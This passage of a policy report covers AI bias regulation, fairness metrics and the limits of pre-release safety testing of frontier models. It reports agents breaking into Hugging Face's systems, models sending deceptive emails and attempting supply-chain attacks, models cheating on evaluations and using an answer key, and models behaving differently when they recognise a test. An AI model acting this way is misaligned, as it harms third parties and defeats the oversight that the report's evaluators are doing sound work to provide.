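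Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that the detailed rules were still in dispute at a hearing on 26 October, including when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that enforcement also depends on a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI.

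Colorado requires more of insurers. A 2021 state law bars them from using outside data and algorithms in ways that discriminate unfairly, and the state's insurance regulator first applied detailed rules to life insurers. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the regulator extended these rules to car and health insurers in August 2025. Those companies have had to be ready to show compliance since 1 July 2026. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), an insurer must have a system to determine whether its models discriminate unfairly by race, and must remedy any unfair discrimination that its quantitative testing detects. Insurers covered by the 2021 law count as complying with the new AI law in their insurance business.

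New York City's law has no such duty to remedy. Colorado's regulator also drafted a rule in September 2023 on how life insurers should run the tests, but it is unclear whether the regulator ever adopted it. Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023) describes the draft. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, a method that New York City doesn't let auditors use. These estimates misclassify some people, but they allow the tests to include applicants who didn't state their race.

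### Washington's two meanings of "bias"

The federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to eliminate the theory from their enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had supported Mobley against Workday, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

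An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Mobley and others can still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws. But the order removes the EEOC as a plaintiff. The EEOC has the best access to evidence because, unlike a rejected applicant, it can investigate and demand records before it goes to court.

At the same time, the government began to demand "unbiased" AI in a different sense. In July 2025 it ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. In December 2025 it issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

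To test a model for political slant, evaluators typically ask it to argue for and against the same policy, or put a question to it in both left-wing and right-wing wording, and then grade whether the answers are equally helpful and fair. Grading requires a view of what a balanced answer would be, and reasonable people disagree about that. A test for group disparity measures how a system's decisions affect people in different groups. It requires data on which group each person belongs to and what the system decided about them, but no assessment of the political content of the system's output.

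A model can therefore pass one test and fail the other. It might write balanced essays about immigration but shortlist far fewer women than men when an agency uses it to sort job applications. The two aims could also conflict. A vendor that adjusted its model to narrow a racial gap might worry that an agency would treat the adjustment as ideological. A law that simply requires "unbiased AI" doesn't specify which test a company should run.

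### Two fair measures that cannot both hold

A legislator has to choose even among tests for group disparity. Suppose a city uses a model to flag welfare applications for investigation, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 40 applications contain serious errors, and in group B, 20 do. In both groups, the model flags three-quarters of the applications with serious errors, and three-quarters of its flags are correct.

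| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 40 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Share of honest applicants flagged | 10 of 60 (17%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |

The city can correctly say that a flag is equally likely to be right whichever group the applicant belongs to, and call the model fair on that basis. But it is also true that an honest applicant in group A is almost three times as likely to be investigated as an honest applicant in group B, so she can call the model unfair.

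Better engineering won't usually remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that the quantities are tied together. If *p* is the share of a group's applications with errors, *v* the share of flags that are correct and *t* the share of bad applications that the model catches, then the share of honest applicants it flags is:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

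If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too, unless the model makes no false accusations or catches nobody. The city could adjust the model to flag 10% of honest applicants in each group, which means 6 people in group A and 8 in group B. If the model still caught 30 bad applications in group A and 15 in group B, 83% of flags in group A would be correct but only 65% in group B, so a flag would be weaker evidence against someone in group B.

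The base rates may also be wrong. If caseworkers used to investigate group A more closely, they would have found more errors there even if both groups made equally many, and the 40 and the 20 would partly reflect where they looked. The impact ratio avoids this problem because it uses only selection rates, so nobody has to know who was honest or qualified. That makes it easy to put into a law, but it also means the ratio can't distinguish a biased tool from an accurate one applied to groups that really do differ.

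A legislator should probably choose a bias measure according to which mistake does the most harm. In welfare investigations, the most harmful mistake is a false accusation, so it makes sense to limit the share of honest applicants whom the model flags. In hiring, employers rarely learn how good the people they rejected would have been, so selection rates may be the best measure available, with a chance for the employer to justify a gap. If the law names no measure, the company can pick the one that makes its product look best. A law could also require companies to publish several measures and attach consequences to only one.

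### Why some results led to change

The evaluations that led to changes each concerned one identifiable system that a single organisation could fix or switch off. That organisation also had a reason to care about the result, whether the prospect of losing customers, a federal lawsuit or an angry city council. The measurements did not have to be especially sophisticated. Buolamwini and Gebru needed little more than photographs and ordinary customer access, and the researchers who tested Facebook bought advertisements as any customer could.

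Hiring software fits this pattern badly. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its products, and that each customer decides which of the disputed features to switch on and how to configure them. A test account therefore can't show an outsider how a particular employer treats its applicants, and the vendor and the employer can each blame the other. The pattern also depends on someone willing to use the evidence, and the federal agencies that pursued Facebook and backed Mobley now have orders not to rely on disparate impact.

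These examples are also somewhat selective, because people remember the evaluations that led to a change. Nobody knows how many companies measured a gap, decided that it was tolerable and told no one. The Workday ruling suggests that a law requiring vendors to file their results with a regulator could bring more of them to light. Judge Beeler protected the company's tests from disclosure partly because it had not given the data to a regulator, so such a law would weaken the case for secrecy. Vendors might respond by testing only what the law required.

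## Do outside tests before release change what developers and governments do?

Outside tests before release have given governments facts about advanced AI models they would probably have lacked otherwise. But it is hard to find a 2026 release that such a test clearly changed. The year's biggest interventions and delays followed a report on a model already on sale, a break-in by OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI's internal tests. Outside evaluators may well have had more influence in private, since developers rarely explain their release decisions.

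### How a test before release works

Testing before release is voluntary in Britain and the United States, so it starts with an agreement between the evaluator and the developer. AISI had begun such tests by February 2024. At the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The terms of these agreements are mostly private, but METR (2026) disclosed some of its own when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

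The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. METR got the final version of Sol and another with the usual restrictions removed. The second version matters because evaluators learn little about whether a model can do a dangerous task if it refuses to try. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk.

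Outside evaluators usually have little time to test a model. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, but only two days of fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the testing period was short. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November. Under President Trump's June order, the government could get up to 30 days of access.

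Most evaluators run a standard set of tasks to compare a new model with older ones, and add tests for whatever currently worries them. The amount of computing a model can use during a test can matter as much as the number of days spent testing. AISI let Claude Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in each attempt to break into a simulated network, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit.

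The evaluator reports its findings to the developer, ideally in enough detail for the developer to reproduce them. For Astra, four private firms looked for ways around the safeguards. They could see which layer of protection had blocked them, and OpenAI asked for records of their attacks so that it could fix weaknesses quickly. According to OpenAI, none of the four firms found a way around the safeguards that met its criteria for seriousness. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways around them, which the company then fixed. The best-documented repairs to Astra's safeguards before launch therefore came from OpenAI's own searches.

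Developers often have a say in what outside evaluators publish. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its post only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic has since offered better terms. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September to let outside evaluators publish their findings. Under the proposal, Anthropic could remove sensitive material but not a finding that was merely unfavourable.

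### Claude Mythos Preview: a restriction that came before the report

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI had early access to it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network had no human defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

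AISI tested a newer version in May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial control exercise that the earlier version had failed, in three of ten.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model too powerful for general release. It announced the model together with Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access for defensive security work. But this was before AISI published its results, and AISI doesn't claim in its report that its tests led to the restriction.

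A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also suggests that AISI's scores didn't determine whether a model was released. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, while Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a little below the figure AISI had given in April. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. OpenAI still released GPT-5.5, while the developer of Mythos Preview made a different decision after similar results.

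The evaluations had a clearer effect on AISI itself. In November 2025 it estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI concluded that tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models, and it promised tests with stronger defences. GPT-6.2 Astra passed one such test in November. AISI also used the April results to urge organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems, though it is unclear how many did.

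The law firm Stephenson Harwood thinks governments wanted independent verification of what Mythos Preview could do. The US government also seems to have taken the model seriously. Anthropic says it worked closely with US officials for the ten weeks up to 30 June as they developed the approach in Trump's order. That work would have begun about two weeks after the model was announced, so Mythos Preview plausibly influenced the order, but the timing is weak evidence on whether AISI's tests did.

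### Claude Fable 5: a report on a model already on sale

The clearest link in 2026 between a safety finding and government action involved a test done after release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

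After the US government learned of Amazon's report, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It then trained a new automated filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI, the US government's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

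This account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which explicitly connects the report to the order and the new classifier. It is less clear what CAISI's tests contributed. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but that is the company's summary of a government result. The tests may have reassured officials enough to lift the controls, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

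Anthropic also says that the finding was minor, because every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in playing the problem down, but if it is right, a weak finding took two of the world's most advanced models off the market for more than two weeks. It had this effect because it reached officials who had the power to act and used it.

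Anthropic responded to this post-release test by promising the government more access in future. It said it would let designated officials test models and their safeguards before broad release if the models materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: a request from the White House

Later that month, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

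The same day, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. METR had caught Sol cheating on its tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. The cheating was so frequent that METR didn't trust any of its own estimates of Sol's abilities. It still concluded, based partly on test scores from OpenAI, that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion was mildly reassuring about self-improvement, but the White House was worried about a different risk.

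TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could get the technology. OpenAI says it had shown the government what the models could do and limited the launch at the government's request. It had also rated all three models High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's own account of its models therefore probably did more to narrow the release than METR's evaluation did.

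Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its limit voluntary, in contrast to the order imposed on Anthropic. The limit was legally voluntary, but the government had forced a competitor to withdraw two models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

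METR investigated afterwards and published its findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked, rather than steal the answers.

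Outside evaluators had already seen milder versions of this behaviour. In June, METR had caught Sol looking for hidden information about its tasks instead of solving them as intended. AISI reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR had been reassured that OpenAI's monitoring caught Sol's misbehaviour and that OpenAI shared what it found, and took this as a sign that the company would also catch more worrying tendencies. But in July, OpenAI's monitoring didn't stop the attack, and the company identified its agents four days after the victim went public. METR had pointed out in June that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

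OpenAI says the break-in led it to introduce strict controls on training and evaluations to fix the weaknesses the incident had revealed. Boise State Public Radio reports that Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after details of the attack emerged. But Amodei had just proposed something similar at Anthropic, so competition between the companies may have mattered too.

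Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, which became public at the end of that month, was probably not a result of the break-in. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reports that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident.

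### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

AISI had its own accident in July, when models in its cybersecurity tests took 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the models had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. AISI said that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, which is fair, but its tests were not supposed to involve members of the public.

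AISI developed a new test to see whether Astra would launch a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, without being asked. The test was based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Astra had to solve a hard cybersecurity challenge on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The whole environment was fake, and other language models simulated the network.

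Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so it might behave better in a real network. AISI was still studying this when OpenAI published the results.

AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra's higher figure probably reflects different test conditions. Either way, the evaluation added something that OpenAI's own testing had missed, because Astra had looked far safer than Sol when OpenAI left vulnerable systems as bait.

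OpenAI published AISI's main findings in the system card on 3 September, the day it released Astra, but hasn't described any changes to the release that resulted from them. It did start monitoring for unauthorised actions when customers use Astra with tools, which is relevant to the risk AISI had found, but it says this system grew out of its experience with using Astra internally. The security company Socket complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the outside findings. A customer who read only the announcement would not have learned that telling Astra explicitly that the internet is off limits is a useful and easy precaution.

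On the day AISI's account came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. AISI had found the same kind of failure in the previous model, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 25 days. That finding could have led OpenAI to test more carefully for the problem or take it more seriously. But so could the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had also dealt with, and an incident on 20 September in which another of its agents got around network controls. The reporting attributes the decision to OpenAI's internal tests, and any outside influence on it is a guess.

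### What governments learn and what they decide

Supporters of voluntary testing say it gives governments knowledge they would otherwise lack. The Astra evaluation is good evidence for this, since AISI found a problem that didn't show up in OpenAI's bait test. AISI has also run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare models from rival companies on equal terms. A government that tested each model after release, as an ordinary customer, would learn about problems later and would usually have to test the model with its safeguards on.

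Voluntary agreements matter less for open-weight models. Once the weights are public, anyone can download and run the model, so governments can test it without the developer's permission. In July, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

Critics object that voluntary testing leaves every decision with the developer. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that voluntary testing can't replace a national security review. MeriTalk reports that he also thinks outside testing organisations lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. On 10 November, he and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review certain models before release, with a possible 30-day extension.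 A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing its model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

The critics are right about the testing arrangements. AISI couldn't have stopped Astra's release, and METR couldn't publish without OpenAI's approval. But "every decision" is too strong, because in June the US government used export controls and political pressure to force Anthropic to withdraw two models and to get OpenAI to limit a third. Neither method requires an evaluation before release.

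The two claims are therefore compatible, and both are mostly true. A government can learn from voluntary testing that a model is dangerous, but it needs some other source of power to act on that. A government with that power can also act without good evidence. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, this is roughly what the government did with Fable 5. A careful test of Amazon's technique on other models before the order might have led to a much milder response.

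### How to tell influence from coincidence

In most of these cases, a test result and a decision came close together, but the public can't see how anyone reached the decision. The most useful evidence would be dated drafts of the release plan. Suppose OpenAI disclosed its plan for Astra from the day before it received AISI's findings, along with the final version. If the two were the same, the findings probably had no effect on the release. If OpenAI had added monitoring or narrowed access, the evidence that the findings influenced the release would be much stronger, particularly if staff cited AISI in internal discussions.

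Evaluators and developers could also keep a joint log of findings and publish it once the developer has fixed the flaws. Suppose outsiders report 40 flaws in a year, and the developer already knew about 25 of them. Repairs to those 25 would be weak evidence of outside influence. If the developer fixes 12 of the other 15 before release, those 12 are a reasonable estimate of what the outsiders changed. The estimate would be slightly too high if the developer would soon have found some of those flaws itself.

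Before a test begins, a developer could write down which result would make it delay the release. Outsiders could then check whether it did what it said. This would be stronger evidence that the test affected the decision than an explanation written afterwards, because a company that has already decided to delay a model can easily credit whichever test makes it look most responsible. It would still help to know whether the company's own tests had already produced the same result.

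These records would miss anything developers do because they expect a test. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It might have done this partly because it expected outsiders to attack the safeguards, or it might have done the same without outside testers. If a law required testing only above a certain amount of computing power, researchers could compare how much work developers put into safeguards for models just above and just below that threshold. But there would be few such models, and developers might deliberately keep some below the threshold.

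## How much can a safety test prove?

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network in all 12 attempts, which proved that the model can do this under those conditions. Twelve failures would have shown only that these testers, with four days and a limited computing budget, had not got the model to succeed. An evaluation can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

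A positive result proves that a model has an ability, but not that the ability is new or would matter outside the test. Anthropic says, for example, that much weaker models could reproduce the demonstration that took Fable 5 off the market. Negative results are a harder problem for regulators, because the case for releasing a model usually rests on testers having looked for something dangerous and not found it.

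### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose evaluators send a model 300 requests for help with a weapon, and it refuses every one. If the model complies with each request independently with probability *p*, the chance that it refuses all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the model would comply with less than about 1% of such requests.

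The shortcut for this calculation is to divide three by the number of trials, here 3/300. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it when nobody in a clinical trial suffers a particular side effect, because the drug could still cause it.

A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million such requests. The true rate could also be zero, and 300 trials are too few to distinguish between the two. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, the evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure.

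AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra for unrequested attacks shows how easily a small test can miss rare misbehavior. The model was explicitly told to stay off the internet but went out of bounds in 2 of 500 runs. If that is its true rate, an evaluator who stopped after 100 runs would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no violations.

Evaluators can learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model refused it during the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest requests to much larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for finding problems early, but a tenfold error in either direction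 is large for a legal limit.

When a task has several stages, the same test results can support very different conclusions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-stage task on which a model fails all ten attempts at each stage. It calculates how many attempts the model could make in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. If the model has to start over after every failure, the bound is 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, the bound is only 10. An intruder who keeps a stolen password after being thrown out of a network is closer to the second case, so a regulator would need to know how much progress an attacker loses after a failed attempt before drawing any conclusion from the 40 failures.

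### Why real use may be worse than the bound

The 1% bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 300. Malicious users also choose their requests rather than sampling them at random. They keep trying until one works and then tell others, so a rare failure can become common within days.

Even seemingly minor choices about a test's format affect the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that testers can't predict the size of the difference from one format alone. A model that passes a multiple-choice test may behave differently once a company connects it to tools and lets it work through a long task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance doesn't reliably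 predict real-world behaviour, a general problem it calls an "evaluation gap".

### Testers who don't try hard enough

A model may have an ability that its testers fail to draw out. On one test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. Barnett and Thiergart report that other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them with several attempts. A regulator who had read only the first result would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

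To assess whether people could misuse a model, testers need to find only the abilities an attacker could find. This is realistic if the attackers are amateurs, but much less so if they work for a foreign intelligence service. It helps if testers have something attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safeguards. Matching human attackers isn't enough if the model itself might misuse its abilities, since it might use some that no human tester had discovered.

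### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published direct evidence that a model's belief about being tested can change its behaviour. As Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Evaluation Differential*, models acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when the researchers added such reasoning. Training the models not to scheme reduced covert behaviour but also made them more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models that were better at spotting tests.

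Newer models are generally better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose team included two AISI researchers, asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, and the weakest models about 76%. Guessing would give 50%. But the study asked the models directly, so the result doesn't show that a model considers whether it's being tested when nobody asks, or that it acts on its conclusion. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones in this ability within months.

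The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the LessWrong user peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But the runs where it suspected a test may have differed in other ways.

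A study by OpenAI found the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the company compared six models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real sessions only approximately.

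So a regulator can't correct for test recognition by assuming that models always look safer in tests than they are. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest asking which kind of claim a test has to support. A claim that the model can do something still holds, because the model did it in the test. A claim that it does so 5% of the time becomes weaker, and a claim that it does so less often than the legal limit may be false. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit is 10%, but the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points. The rate in real use is then 25%, so the model exceeds the limit even though it passed the test. More runs of the same test wouldn't reveal this.

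Reading a model's reasoning helps show whether it recognises a test, but it misses some cases. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined models' internal computations and found signs of test recognition in 26% of the problems on one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In a different evaluation, only about 9% of a model's transcripts explicitly mentioned a suspicion of being tested. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them is only suggestive. Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

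Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real internal transcripts. OpenAI warns that even if one generation of models doesn't recognize such a test, the next may. The alternative is to watch models in real use, where they are less likely to act as if they were being tested. Krywko quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce, objecting that sampling real conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate problems.

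### One model, three scores

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it.

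| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A law might require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. By METR's standard method, Sol falls well below that threshold. If the cheating is left out or counted as success, Sol is far above it. The model and its answers are the same in all three rows, so the developer's legal duties would depend on how the cheating was scored.

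None of these rules is obviously right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but nobody knows whether that's true. Counting it as a success credits the model for exploiting a bug in the test that a real project probably wouldn't contain. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. If the regulator is worried about hacking, the cheating is evidence of a relevant skill.

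Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the situation to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots. METR had estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes) for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and judged it a low-risk improvement. That whole range is far below 40 hours, so an imprecise measurement would have been good enough. A regulator needs precision mainly when a model is near the threshold, and Sol shows that the measurement may fail in those cases.

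A model can also recognize a test and cheat on it. In an incident that Anthropic disclosed in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions on a test of its web research skills. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model worked out which benchmark the questions came from, found the answer key and used it.

### Old tests and changed models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that the differences between them may be noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 widely used benchmarks and, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found 29 of them highly or very highly saturated. Saturation was only slightly less common among new benchmarks than old ones, affecting 42.9% of those under two years old and 54.5% of those over five.

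A saturated test of dangerous skills, one on which models already get top scores, can still show that a model has crossed a low threshold. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, for example, was a good reason for OpenAI to look further. But a full score doesn't measure how much more the model can do, so it can't show whether next year's model is twice as dangerous. A benchmark named in a statute could soon become saturated and have the same limitation.

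The product may also change after the test. A developer can update the model or replace its filters, and a customer can connect it to new tools without telling anyone. The newer version of Mythos Preview, for example, completed an exercise the earlier one had failed. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy conclude in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that certifying a system at one point in time doesn't work if the system keeps changing.

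Some frameworks try to deal with this by looking for early warning signs, such as a simpler skill that should appear before the dangerous one. This works if there is enough time between the two to run another test. Barnett and Thiergart say this isn't guaranteed, because one improvement in training could produce both skills at once.

### Is it enough to ask questions?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With queries alone, an auditor has to find the inputs that trigger failures by trial and error. With access to the model's parameters, an auditor can search for those inputs systematically, look for signs of what the model represents internally, or train the model further to see whether a hidden ability appears.

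*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least query access, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim was reasonable for many AI systems in 2024, but it is hard to maintain for models that can tell an auditor from a customer. In August 2026, Transluce found that models answered somewhat more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, though Krywko notes that the effects were small on average.

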